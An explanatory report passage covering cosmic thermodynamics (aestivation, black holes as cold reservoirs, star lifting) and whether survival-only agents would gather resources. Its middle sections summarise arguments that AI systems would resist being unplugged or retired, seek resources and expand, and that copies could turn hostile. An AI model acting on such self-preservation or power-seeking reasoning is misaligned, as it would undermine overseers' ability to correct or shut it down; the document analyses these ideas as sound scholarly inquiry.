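Here the patient user does about a hundred times better, as Sandberg and colleagues said. The advantage comes from the heat that the greedy user discarded at 3 K. The formula assumes that the reservoir's heat capacity stays constant, which is not true of real solids near absolute zero, but the advantage does not depend on this assumption.

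### Enclosing part of the sky

Bennett and colleagues then proposed a way for the agent to work early without throwing the heat away. The agent builds a large, empty, well-insulated container and seals it when the sky and the container's walls are both at 3 K. Radiation at that temperature fills the space inside. The sky keeps cooling as the universe expands, but the walls do not expand, so the radiation inside stays at 3 K.

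The agent now has a second reservoir. It can run its engine between the 300 K matter and the container, and move the entropy of its errors into the radiation inside. The heat stays in a container the agent controls, so the agent can still use it when the sky is colder.

The example of one joule of work shows why nothing is lost. The numbers below, in units of 10²² bits, follow from Landauer's limit and the efficiency of an ideal engine, assuming a container large enough to stay at 3 K.

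| What the agent does with the joule | Erased now (sky at 3 K) | Erased later (sky at 0.03 K) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it now and releases the heat into the sky | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Saves it | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| Uses it now and keeps the heat in a container | 3.5 | 345 | 348 |

In the last row, the joule is stored in the container as heat at 3 K. When the sky cools to 0.03 K, an engine can turn 99 percent of that heat back into work, which erases 345 units. The remaining one percent would have erased another 3.5 units, the same number that the agent erased early.

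The container would have to be enormous. Radiation at 3 K is so thin that a cube of it would have to be about 74 kilometres on a side to absorb one joule while warming by only one percent. Cold solid or liquid matter can absorb far more heat in the same space, so an agent would use that first. Enclosed radiation still matters to the argument because an agent whose existing cold matter is full can put more entropy in new containers, for as long as it can find matter for the walls.

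### What is left of aestivation

Bennett and colleagues concluded that an agent has a reason to postpone its erasures only when two conditions hold. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough that no heat flows within that matter or out into the sky without doing useful work. It must also have exhausted that matter, leaving it all at one temperature so that no engine can run on differences within it. From then on, the cooling sky is the only source of negentropy left, and waiting brings the gain given by the formula.

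Today's universe is not like this. The same conclusion holds for an agent that does not care about computation, because the same options exist for any activity that uses negentropy. Bennett and colleagues mention galaxy-scale art projects, where friction plays the same role as errors in a computer.

The comment's argument against waiting also gives an agent another reason to expand. Sandberg and colleagues valued matter mainly as fuel, and matter at a uniform temperature is poor fuel. According to the comment, even that matter is worth taking, because an agent can build containers from it to hold more of the entropy it would otherwise release into space. Such matter would have no thermodynamic value in a universe that was not cooling. An agent that wants as much activity as possible therefore has more to gain from gathering everything within reach than the aestivation hypothesis suggests.

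The comment also leaves most of the value of a cold future intact. The supercluster store from the previous section could power about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures if a civilization used it in the cold over 10³³ years. If the civilization instead turned the whole store into heat now and enclosed it as radiation in a volume as large as the supercluster, the radiation would be at about 11 K and would have absorbed the entropy of about 2 × 10⁸⁴ erasures, roughly a millionth of the total. The rest would still depend on a colder sky. Early activity would take nothing away from later erasures, but for an agent that simply counts erasures, it would add almost nothing.

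Such an agent might even prefer to wait, because stored heat leaks out of its container. Unburnt hydrogen keeps its energy without insulation, while heat at a few kelvins has to be insulated for hundreds of billions of years. If a tenth of the heat escapes, the agent loses about a tenth of what it could have done.

The comment matters more to an agent that fears it might not wake up. In the previous section, a cautious agent had to choose between a long life now and a small chance of a much longer one later. It avoids that choice if it can live now on the differences already present in its matter and store the heat. It can also hold most of its hydrogen in reserve and burn only what it needs, so that leaks affect only the small part it has used.

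### Black holes as ready-made cold

An agent that wants somewhere colder than the sky may not need to wait or build anything. A black hole of mass M has the temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk),

where G is the gravitational constant. Heavier holes are colder. Any hole of more than about 4.5 × 10²² kilograms, some 60 percent of the Moon's mass, is already colder than today's background radiation. A hole of one solar mass is at 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, so in principle an agent that dropped its waste heat into it could erase about 40 million times as many bits per joule as it could by radiating into the sky. For a hole of a billion solar masses the factor is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

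An agent can approach those figures only by working very slowly. Suppose it builds a shell around the billion-solar-mass hole, shields the outside from the sky and lets the inside radiate into the hole. The heat the hole absorbs grows as the fourth power of the shell's temperature. At 0.003 K the shell can shed about 3 billion watts, the output of a few large power stations, and each joule erases a thousand times as many bits as it would under a 3 K sky. At 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, the working temperature of the supercluster civilization, it can shed only about a seventh of a watt. That civilization used 5.7 × 10²¹ watts, which would heat the shell to more than 3 K, so it would do better to radiate into the open sky.

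A single black hole is therefore of little use to a civilization that wants to use the energy of a whole supercluster, but it could work very well for a small agent that only wants to survive. Real black holes of this size sit in the centres of galaxies, where infalling gas can be extremely hot, so the agent would first have to keep the gas away.

The temperature difference between the sky and a black hole can also supply work. In *Life under a black sun*, Opatrný, Richterek and Bakala (2016) imagined a planet that draws energy from the background radiation and sheds its waste heat into a black hole. If the hole looks as large in the planet's sky as the Sun does in ours, an Earth-sized planet could get only about 910 watts today. On the closest stable orbit around a non-spinning hole, the planet moves so fast that the radiation ahead of it appears much hotter, which raises the power to about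 200 million watts. Close to a rapidly spinning hole, the power reaches 6.7 billion watts, which Opatrný and colleagues compare to the needs of a small country. A shell around a hole of one solar mass would yield about 250 watts, according to *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021).

This arrangement lasts until the sky becomes colder than the hole, which then starts to return the heat as Hawking radiation. But a hole of a billion solar masses takes well over 10⁹⁰ years to evaporate, so an agent whose atoms decay after 10³³ or 10³⁷ years would recover almost none of the energy that way.

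Physicists do not fully agree on how much energy it takes to put information into a black hole. The usual calculation gives a minimum of kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature of the hole, because the hole has to grow enough to hold the extra entropy. Kudler-Flam and Penington (2025), in *It costs nothing to teleport information into a black hole*, argue that an effect called black hole decoherence gets around this minimum. Even if they are right, an agent that erased information by teleporting it into a hole would use up entangled particles, which are themselves an ordered resource.

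Other cold reservoirs are harder to use. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) lists the neutrinos left over from the Big Bang, at 1.95 K, and a possible background of gravitational waves, at less than 1 K. Both barely interact with ordinary matter, so an agent would have great difficulty transferring heat to them.

### The price of speed

Any real computer uses negentropy to drive its computation forwards, as well as to erase errors. Without this drive, its steps would run backwards as often as forwards. The drive produces entropy much as friction does. In the most realistic models of reversible computing, the entropy per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so a computer running at half speed produces half as much entropy per step.

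Slower is not always better, because errors keep arriving while the computer works. Let a step take a time τ. If driving it produces a/τ bits of entropy and errors add b bits per second (b here is an error rate), then each step uses

a/τ + bτ

bits of negentropy. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, at τ = √(a/b), where it comes to 2√(ab). For example, let a step of one second need one bit for driving, and let errors add a hundredth of a bit per second. The best step lasts 10 seconds and uses 0.2 bits. Steps of one second or of 100 seconds would each use about five times as much. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold would lengthen the best step to 100 seconds and reduce its use to 0.02 bits.

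Memories make fewer errors when they are cold, and Sandberg and colleagues listed this as a benefit of a colder universe. They wrote that an agent cannot get the same benefit from refrigeration without dissipating energy. Bennett and colleagues call that a mistake. A charged battery can pump heat from one body to another, and an engine running on the resulting temperature difference can later recharge the battery. The agent has to set negentropy aside to keep its computer cold but gets it back when the computer warms up. Refrigeration does not reduce the resources each erasure uses, but it prevents errors, so fewer erasures are needed, and an agent can start it today. In practice, the agent would also have to keep pumping out any heat that leaked in.

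In a blog post on the comment, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson agreed with Sandberg and colleagues that advanced civilizations might run slowly, but he concluded that they should start early because that leaves more time for each step. The argument is sound but weak for an agent with a very long future, since waiting a trillion years out of 10³³ uses one part in 10²¹ of the available time. The argument matters more for an agent that expects to be destroyed or displaced much sooner.

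Hanson's other reason for a civilization to stay active was that it needs to watch for attackers and be ready to respond. Sandberg and colleagues had already proposed leaving automatic systems on guard while the civilization slept. The disagreement is therefore about how much activity a good defence takes, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the attackers would be like.

### Sandberg's earlier objection, and what remains open

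Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply to the comment. The closest thing is a mailing-list exchange from three years before their paper was printed in 2017. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, accepted that an agent could swap a random bit for a zero in a clean memory, or push disorder into a store of spinning matter. But he asked how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the cosmic background radiation. He also suspected that making such ordered stores would take more free energy now than in the colder future.

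Hanson (2014) answered that every store of negentropy is equivalent to a large memory full of zeros, and that the background is in effect one of these stores. By 2019 he and his co-authors took a more careful position. They agreed that releasing entropy into the open sky at today's temperature sacrifices a later gain, and they relied on enclosed radiation to avoid this. The same distinction settles Sandberg's suspicion. Making an ordered store takes less energy later if the heat from making it goes into the open sky, but the agent loses nothing by making it early if the heat stays in a reservoir it controls.

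Later writers have mostly reported the dispute without adding to it. *Slysh haloes* summarizes the comment and notes that the search it proposes does not depend on who is right. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mentions in passing that aestivation has been criticized on thermodynamic and opportunity-cost grounds.

Bennett and colleagues said they had corrected an argument in thermodynamics and had not modelled the real universe. They assumed an infinite heat bath, but the real background radiation thins out as it cools, so a machine exchanges heat with it ever more slowly. A finite region of space also contains only a finite number of the waves that can carry heat away, which they warned might by itself invalidate both their own argument and the one they were criticizing. The photon's mass could also matter. Experiments show only that it is below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts,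 and a far smaller mass would still change how radiation behaves near the de Sitter temperature, where its typical energy is about 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts.

They also left open how well any wall can insulate, and what happens when a machine's atoms are too coarse for the tiny amounts of energy involved. A closing remark, which seems half playful, suggests a way around the first problem. Dark matter hardly interacts with anything, so a civilization able to make it could store most of its mass as dark matter and convert it back when needed.

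The model also leaves out gravity, although gravitating systems can hold far more entropy than uniform warm matter. Hanson pointed out in 2014 that matter usually reaches its maximum entropy through huge black holes, which take a long time to build and to draw energy from. He thought that this, more than the temperature of the sky, would determine when civilizations use their negentropy. Gurses puts the limit for everything inside one cosmic horizon at about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations if dark energy is constant, whether the entropy goes into heat or into ordered matter. An agent that reached this limit could do nothing more, whenever it started.

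## Which survival goals can ever be satisfied

The dispute over waiting mostly concerns agents that want as much computation as possible. An agent that only wants to survive may want far less, depending on what it counts as surviving. It might want reasonable confidence of reaching a certain date, the best possible chance of reaching it, the longest expected lifetime, the best chance of lasting forever, or the most subjective time. Only the first of these goals can clearly be satisfied. For the others, extra resources nearly always help a little, so the agent has to weigh that help against the danger of getting them.

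### One agent, five goals

An agent that runs on a constant one watt uses about a twentieth of the power of a human brain. If it could convert matter completely into energy, one kilogram would yield 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and keep it running for about 2.85 billion years. It would need 3.5 kilograms to last 10 billion years. These figures for the agent are this report's own calculations.

Accidents could still destroy the agent, so it builds identical units, each with its own 3.5 kilograms of fuel, and places them far apart. If each unit independently has a 10 percent chance of failing before the date, the chance that two units both fail is 1 percent. An agent content with a 99 percent chance of success therefore gains nothing from having more than 7 kilograms of fuel.

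An agent that wants the highest possible chance of survival would keep building units. A third unit cuts the risk to one in 1,000, and each further unit cuts it tenfold. The Earth's mass could fuel about 1.7 × 10²⁴ units, and the chance of losing them all would still be above zero. Long before the agent had built that many, common-mode risks would matter more than separate failures, and it would spend its resources on reducing the common-mode risks. Its goal has an upper limit of a 100 percent chance, but it isn't satiable because the agent can never reach that limit.

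*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) defines this kind of goal for an agent with a limited budget, which at every step chooses the action most likely to keep it alive until a set time. Such a goal can make an agent reckless. If the one-watt agent has only 3 kilograms, it will fall short of its date. It can safely collect another 0.4 kilograms, or gamble on a 10 percent chance of gaining 0.6 kilograms and a 90 percent chance of losing everything. The safe option would certainly leave it about 300 million years short, so it gambles. An agent that wanted the longest expected lifetime would take the safe option, which gives it 9.7 billion years, while the gamble gives it an average of about a billion.

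For an agent that wants as many expected years as possible, each kilogram adds 2.85 billion years if nothing can go wrong. If there is a constant chance h of destruction per year, a store that would last L years gives an expected lifetime of

(1 − e^(−hL)) / h.

With h at one in a billion, the first kilogram of fuel gives the agent 942 million expected years. The second adds 55 million, the third 3 million, and the tenth about two and a half days. At that level of risk, no amount of fuel can raise the total above a billion years. But if the agent halves h, a single kilogram gives it 1.5 billion expected years, so after the first kilogram or two it should work on safety rather than gather more fuel.

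If an agent has any chance of lasting forever, its expected lifetime is infinite, whether that chance is 1 percent or 99 percent. The goal of maximizing expected years then gives it no reason to prefer the better odds.

The agent could aim for the best chance of lasting forever. If its power use cannot fall below some minimum and it can reach only finite matter, that chance is zero whatever it does. Extra resources are then worthless to it because its goal is impossible, not because it has enough. If Dyson's scheme works, a small store of energy is sufficient, but extra copies of the agent still improve the odds slightly. An agent that is unsure should plan as if Dyson were right, even if it thinks that very unlikely, because its choices can affect this goal only if he is.

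An agent that wants subjective time can almost always use more energy. It can think for longer or, if its time is limited, think faster.

| What the agent wants | What extra resources add | Does their value reach zero? |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate chance of reaching a date | Safety, up to the level it accepts | Yes |
| The highest chance of reaching a date | Ever smaller gains in safety | Only if it cannot reduce any remaining danger |
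| The most expected years | Running time and safety | Fuel loses its value if there is a fixed deadline; safety keeps some |
| The best chance of lasting forever | A little safety, if lasting forever is possible | It is zero from the start if lasting forever is impossible |
| The most subjective time | More moments of experience | Only if it can neither last longer nor think faster |

### If matter has a lifetime

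Running the one-watt agent for 10³⁴ years takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms of fuel, or 0.6 of the Earth's mass. With fusion alone, it would need about 150 times as much fuel, or more than a quarter of Jupiter's mass in hydrogen. If all matter decayed at the end of that period, extra fuel would not extend the agent's life, and even a goal of living as many years as possible could be fully satisfied. If matter lasts, each additional 0.6 of the Earth's mass adds another 10³⁴ years, without limit.

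A satiable goal can still require enormous resources. Keeping ten billion human bodies alive for 10³⁴ years, at 200 watts each, would take the mass of 3.5 million Suns.

Proton decay would not be a sudden deadline, however. If protons have an average lifetime τ, some survive much longer, and an agent with a large reserve could keep replacing its decaying parts. Its fuel would be decaying too. If it draws no energy from the decays, a store of mass M lasts for

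τ ln(1 + M/M₀),

where M₀ is the mass the agent would burn in a time τ. The table uses a lifetime of 10³⁴ years, which makes M₀ equal to 3.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms.

| Store for a one-watt agent | Years if protons are stable | Years if protons decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 of the Earth's mass | 10³⁴ | 0.7 × 10³⁴ |
| The Earth | 1.7 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| The Sun | 6 × 10³⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁵ |
| The ordinary matter of a supercluster (10⁴³ kg) | 3 × 10⁵² | 4.2 × 10³⁵ |

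Gradual decay therefore leaves the goal open-ended, but it makes extra matter far less valuable. A supercluster would sustain the agent only about 40 times as long as the Earth alone would.

### Do years asleep count?

An agent could make its fuel last much longer by sleeping. If the one-watt agent is awake for one day in every thousand and uses nothing while asleep, a kilogram lasts 2.85 trillion years, but its total waking time is still 2.85 billion years.

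An agent that counts every calendar year in which it exists gains enormously by sleeping. It has no reason to wake except to repair itself, so its best strategy may be to become a frozen record that nobody ever reads. If an agent counts only waking years, and each waking year always takes the same energy, sleeping gains it nothing and exposes it to more accidents.

An agent that counts moments of experience has the same reason to aestivate as a computation maximizer. One that counts calendar years would also stay quiet, but it would do so to save fuel and would have no reason to become active once the universe had cooled. From a distance, the two kinds of agent might look the same for a trillion years.

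What counts as existing also depends on what the agent thinks it is. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that software agents could copy themselves, change bodies and exchange memories. He suggested that keeping the same goals might be a key part of survival for such agents. A stored description of those goals, with instructions for rebuilding a mind that has them, might then be enough for the agent to survive. An agent that identifies with an unbroken stream of experience, however, might count even a short sleep as death.

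### Why almost any goal might call for more resources

Most of the work on whether agents would gather resources concerns artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless explicitly counteracted. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible. It cannot win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It can also use more computing power to play better, and money to hire tutors. Getting resources early is better because the robot can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Since most resources are in space, Omohundro expected such systems to explore it.

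The chess robot needs to survive in order to play chess, but a survival-only agent has survival as its final goal, so resources are useful to it only if they make its life longer or safer. Bostrom argued that they would, because even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build stronger defences and computers for better planning. These projects could easily take more than one planet's worth of material.

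Gathering that material might also take very little effort. An agent would need to build and launch only one self-copying probe, whose descendants would gather the material. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of the speed of light takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, the energy in half a gram of matter. The one-watt agent would give up about 1.4 million years of running time to launch a probe that might find a planet it could use. Bostrom concluded that such an agent might keep expanding indefinitely, even if each addition helped it much less than the last.

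He also argued that a limited goal would not necessarily stop an agent from using more resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck its count, becoming slightly more certain each time. If it has nothing better to do, it never has to stop. Similarly, an agent that only wants to survive could keep testing its backups and looking for dangers it may have missed.

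*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, extends this argument. An AI with many goals will want everything within reach if there is just one it can never fully satisfy. A survival-only agent has a single goal, so it avoids that problem, but it may face two others the supplement describes. It may never be certain that it has succeeded, and it has something to defend until the end of time. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use extra resources to make sure nobody ever repainted it.

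### Is everything useful worth pursuing?

Several philosophers have since questioned the step from "resources would help" to "the agent will go and get them". Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail. Gallow then modelled a rational agent with randomly chosen desires. When offered two options, this agent is equally likely to prefer either. It has some general tendencies, such as choosing options that leave less to chance or keep more choices open for later, but none towards survival or gathering resources.

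These results have little bearing on a survival-only agent, because its desires are not random. Gallow's point about costs is more relevant. A cost is something an agent does not want, so the costs of gathering resources depend on the agent's desires. A survival-only agent does not mind effort, boredom, or harm to others that never affects its own survival. The only costs that matter to it are the resources it spends and the risks it takes.

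For the same reason, one of the main objections in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) does not apply to a survival-only agent. Thorstad remarks that he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with only one goal has no other concerns to restrain it. But Thorstad also insists that showing agents would seek some power does not show how much they would seek, and this objection does apply. A survival-only agent clearly has a reason to collect its first few kilograms of fuel, but showing that it would collect a galaxy takes a separate argument.

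Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proving that power is, in a precise sense, useful for most goals. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power in this sense can rank every pair of options unless the agent's final goals are known. For example, an agent may have to choose between a large, visible store with more fuel and material and a small, hidden one that is safer from attack. "Seek power" does not settle the choice, and even if the agent is known to want survival, the answer depends on what other agents exist.

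### Agents that stop at enough

The simplest reply to Bostrom is that an agent can accept a level of success and stop there, which decision theorists call satisficing. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips that is satisfied once it is 90 percent sure it has made ten. A maximizer with a limited goal would keep counting its paperclips. Likewise, the one-watt agent with a 99 percent target can stop at two units and 7 kilograms of fuel.

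The article objects that an agent able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about a lazy person who could, with very little effort, create a hard-working servant that might do a great deal.

These objections show only that a satisficer might end up expanding, not that it must. A satisficer is equally content with any plan that reaches its target, including building two units and stopping. A survival-only agent may also have a special reason not to rewrite itself. If it counts keeping its goals as part of survival, turning into a maximizer would be a kind of death. Creating a powerful servant would avoid this, but the servant could become a threat.

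Another approach is to have the agent hit a target exactly rather than meet or exceed it. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal a chosen number. If the variable is years of life and the target is 10 billion, the agent has a reason to refuse extra fuel. But it would just as readily accept a 1 percent chance of living a trillion years and a 99 percent chance of dying at once, because that also averages 10 billion years. Setting a target for the probability of surviving to a given date avoids this gamble, though an agent that aimed for exactly 99 percent would turn down extra safety even if it required no extra resources.

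Someone else might also provide what the agent needs. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers granting AI systems' easily fulfilled wishes, possibly including a wish not to be retired. It warns that this will not work indefinitely, because there would still be a high risk of AI systems far more powerful than humanity taking control. A survival-only agent would have a separate reason to doubt a promise to keep it running, since the promise depends on whoever makes it and even a small chance of its being broken adds up over billions of years.

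### Would impatience limit the agent's appetite?

An agent that cares less about distant years has less reason to stockpile. If it discounts future life by one part in a billion per year, the formula is the same as for a constant danger of that size. The second kilogram is then worth about a seventeenth as much as the first, and the tenth is worth almost nothing.

Bostrom argued that discounting would not stop an agent from expanding. The agent would now place very little value on the resources that a probe launched in 100 million years would bring back, but it would also give very little weight to the effort of launching it. Discounting therefore does not change whether the launch is worthwhile when the time comes.

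This reasoning works when the risk and the benefit come close together in time, as they do for defences that take effect immediately, but it works less well for fuel. If the one-watt agent already has 10 kilograms, it will not need another kilogram for 28 billion years, but any danger in fetching it comes now. At the same discount rate, that delay makes the benefit about two trillion times smaller. Even a slightly impatient agent should therefore postpone the trip until its store runs low, provided it can be confident that there will still be fuel to fetch.

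### The dangers of growing

Collecting resources could shorten an agent's life. A large store is easier to see and more tempting to steal, and an agent that expands may frighten its neighbours. Omohundro expected rational systems to get resources from others through trade, manipulation, theft or even murder, so every expanding agent has reason to fear the rest. Sandberg and colleagues reasoned that two large, mature civilizations would be about equally strong where they met. They could fight, agree on a border or, if their goals were compatible, merge. Fighting would make sense only if it prevented greater losses later, and either side could make an invasion pointless by threatening to destroy its own resources. An agent that only wants to survive should accept a border readily, because it has little use for what lies beyond, but its neighbour might not agree.

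Copies can also become a threat to the original. Omohundro noted that an agent with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. If a copy a thousand light-years away changes, the original can't find out for at least a thousand years. Copies protect against separate accidents, but a single hostile one could start a war. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile, a million copies give a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

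Bostrom similarly allowed that even an agent with no rivals might avoid technologies that would threaten its internal stability or make a breakup more dangerous. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* cites a warning by the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman that probes copying themselves without limit could spread through the galaxy like an infection. It proposes a more cautious design in which each successful probe would produce only two or three others, and the civilization that launched them could shut down any of them. The network would still grow to between a million and a billion sites within a few million years, so the shutdown system would have to be extremely reliable.

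Even tiny dangers of this kind can limit growth. The earlier agent wants the highest possible chance of lasting 10 billion years, and each of its units has a 10 percent chance of failing. If adding a unit also carries a one-in-a-trillion chance of provoking an attack that destroys them all, the agent should stop at twelve units, with a total of 42 kilograms of fuel. The twelfth unit is worth adding because it reduces the risk of accidentally losing every unit by about nine in a trillion. The thirteenth would reduce that risk by only 0.9 in a trillion, slightly less than the risk of attack it adds.

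This is the main weakness in Bostrom's claim that an agent might keep expanding despite steeply declining returns. His claim holds if expansion has almost no downside, but for an agent that only wants to survive, any added danger is a downside. Expansion still makes sense for such an agent if it removes a larger danger than it creates. If all twelve units are near one star that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying them, moving some to another star is well worth a one-in-a-trillion risk.

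The astronomer Sergey Popov has argued that rational AI advisers might make galactic expansion unattractive if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* replies that spreading out still makes sense as protection against disaster. The reply is convincing for an agent that only wants to survive, but it justifies building scattered refuges more readily than collecting all available matter.

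### Can a small agent safely stay at home?

An agent with a limited goal could be content with the matter around it, like the "stay at home" civilizations in Sandberg and colleagues' endnote. Such civilizations would not explain the empty sky even if they were common, because any impatient neighbours would still be visible.

The risk of staying small depends on who might arrive. Sandberg and colleagues expected defenders to have an advantage, because they can keep far more equipment at home than an attacker can transport across space. But a large civilization can continue sending forces from an ever wider region. The paper suggests that such a civilization might rationally ignore small ones or prevent them from ever appearing. A quiet agent might escape notice if it held only a few tonnes of matter, but a whole planet would be worth taking.

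The case for expanding is therefore strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. Tarsney reached a related conclusion, that power in general predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute control. An agent in that position could remove most outside threats and would have little to fear from being seen, though it would still have to trust its own copies. Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion likewise assumes an agent without significant opposition, and he acknowledged that the possibility of other powerful agents complicates it in ways nobody fully understands.

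## What is lost by not collecting now: starlight, gas and receding galaxies

An agent that stays at home now can start collecting later, but there will be less to collect. Stars are burning fuel that nobody uses, some matter is falling into black holes or drifting out of galaxies, and the expansion of space is carrying most other galaxies away. How much the agent loses by waiting depends on what it can do with matter and on what it wants.

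### What a star uses up by shining

Stellar waste is the matter and free energy that stars use up while nobody harvests them. Sandberg and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the Sun's present output by a life of 10 billion years, which gives 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules. By E = mc², that is equivalent to 0.068 percent of the Sun's mass. Heavier stars shine more brightly but for less time, so they lose about the same fraction. An agent that could turn any matter completely into energy would therefore lose less than a thousandth of the energy available from a star by letting it shine for its whole life.

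This estimate leaves out the Sun's old age, when it will swell into a red giant up to 2,800 times as bright as today. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulated the Sun's evolution and found that the Sun will end as a white dwarf with 54 percent of its present mass. Nearly all of the white dwarf will be carbon and oxygen, made from gas that was originally about 70 percent hydrogen. Fusing this gas releases about 0.3 percent of the Sun's mass as energy, four or five times the published figure.

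For an agent that can use only fusion, the loss is serious. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 percent of its mass, so a star that has radiated 0.068 percent of its mass has already fused hydrogen equal to about a tenth of its mass. Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that matter spiralling into a black hole can give off 5.7 percent of its mass as light, which is more than fusion releases but less than complete conversion would.

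| How the agent gets energy | Yield, as a share of a star's mass | Starlight lost in 10 billion years, compared with that yield | Starlight lost over the Sun's whole life, compared with that yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversion | 100% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Dropping matter into a black hole | 5.7% | About 1% | About 5% |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.5% | About 14% | More than half |

Sandberg and colleagues expect ordinary matter to approach 20 percent hydrogen, 60 percent helium and 20 percent heavier elements over about a trillion years. A civilization that ran on fusion and slept that long would lose more than two thirds of its hydrogen. Waiting would still be better if it wanted to compute as much as possible, because the delay can multiply the computation from each joule several hundred thousand times.

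Burning also looks more wasteful if an agent counts negentropy instead of energy, as Bennett and colleagues recommend. A burnt-out star has almost as much energy as a new one, because nearly all its mass is still there, but measured by negentropy its ash is worth only what the agent can still get out of it. The agent also loses two uses of the light that escapes, because if it had contained its waste heat, it could have used each joule now and again later, when the sky is colder.

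### Slowing the stars down

An agent that wants to stop this waste could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. But the star would still burn at the same rate, so the agent would have to use the energy at once or store it. Slowing the burning would leave the energy in the fuel.

One way to slow a star's fusion is to reflect its light back at it. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) explains that a star has a negative heat capacity, so it cools when it gains energy. The extra energy makes the star expand against its gravity, which lowers the pressure and temperature at its centre and slows fusion.

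Page (2022), in *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere*, worked out what would happen if no light escaped at all. The Sun would first burn for some tens of millions of years, until it had released enough energy to spread out into a ball of gas at a single temperature. The lowest temperature it could then reach is

T = 5.7 million K × (R☉ / R),

where R☉ is the Sun's present radius and R is the radius of the mirror. With a mirror as wide as the Earth's orbit, this is about 26,000 K. Fusion would almost stop, and the Sun could last until its protons decayed.

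Page offered this as a thought experiment, and imperfect mirrors would have far less effect. According to *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), the astronomers Huston and Wright found that a mirror must return at least 45 percent of a Sun-like star's light to change its nuclear output by 1 percent.

Another approach is to change the star itself. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces this idea to the astrophysicist Hubert Reeves, who suggested in 1985 that stirring fresh hydrogen into the Sun's core could make it last about ten times as long. That year, David Criswell described removing gas from a star's surface, which became known as star lifting. A lighter star presses less heavily on its core, so it burns more slowly.

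Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated that a civilization could stop the Sun from growing brighter by removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of its gas a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. The Sun would then burn hydrogen in its core for a total of 16 billion years instead of 10 billion if the civilization threw the gas out of the solar system, or 20 billion if it stored the gas close to the Sun. Removing the gas would take between 0.03 and 3 percent of the Sun's energy output, depending on the method.

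Harry's simulation gives a much less hopeful result. It removed gas two and a half times as fast, but the core's hydrogen lasted only 5.1 billion more years instead of 4.7 billion. The results probably differ because Scoggins and Kipping pieced together the Sun's future from models of naturally lighter stars. They acknowledged that a star made lighter by lifting would have an older core, with more of its hydrogen already spent. Removing surface gas adds no fuel to the core, but in Harry's simulation it did keep the Sun cooler, and the Earth stayed in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion more years instead of 1.7 billion.

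Scoggins and Kipping also considered reducing the Sun to a red dwarf of a tenth of its mass. Such small stars mix their gas thoroughly, so the civilization could feed the lifted hydrogen back in and take helium out. The Sun's original mass would fuel ten red dwarf lifetimes of 5 trillion years each, or 50 trillion years in total. At the rate they suggest, removing nine tenths of the Sun would take about 9 billion years, so the plan works only if lifting slows the Sun's ageing. The civilization would also need to keep all that gas in a stable orbit, which they describe as a massive hurdle.

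Gas outside stars keeps its fusion energy, and an agent with modest needs can use that gas. Harry calculated that the fusion fuel in the solar system's giant planets holds 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. If a civilization burned this fuel only as needed and beamed the light to the Earth, the fuel could replace sunlight for 9.1 × 10¹⁵ years, about two million times as long as the Sun will keep burning hydrogen in its core. The fuel amounts to only a fiftieth of one percent of the Sun's mass, but it would last that long because its light would all go to the Earth, which catches less than one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light.

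Leaving a dying star also takes far less energy than preserving it. Scoggins and Kipping estimated that moving ten billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light would take at least 4.5 × 10²⁹ joules, which is about 20 minutes of the Sun's total output. Even the easier kind of star lifting takes 10³⁹ joules, or more than 80,000 years of that output.

### Black holes, winds and collisions

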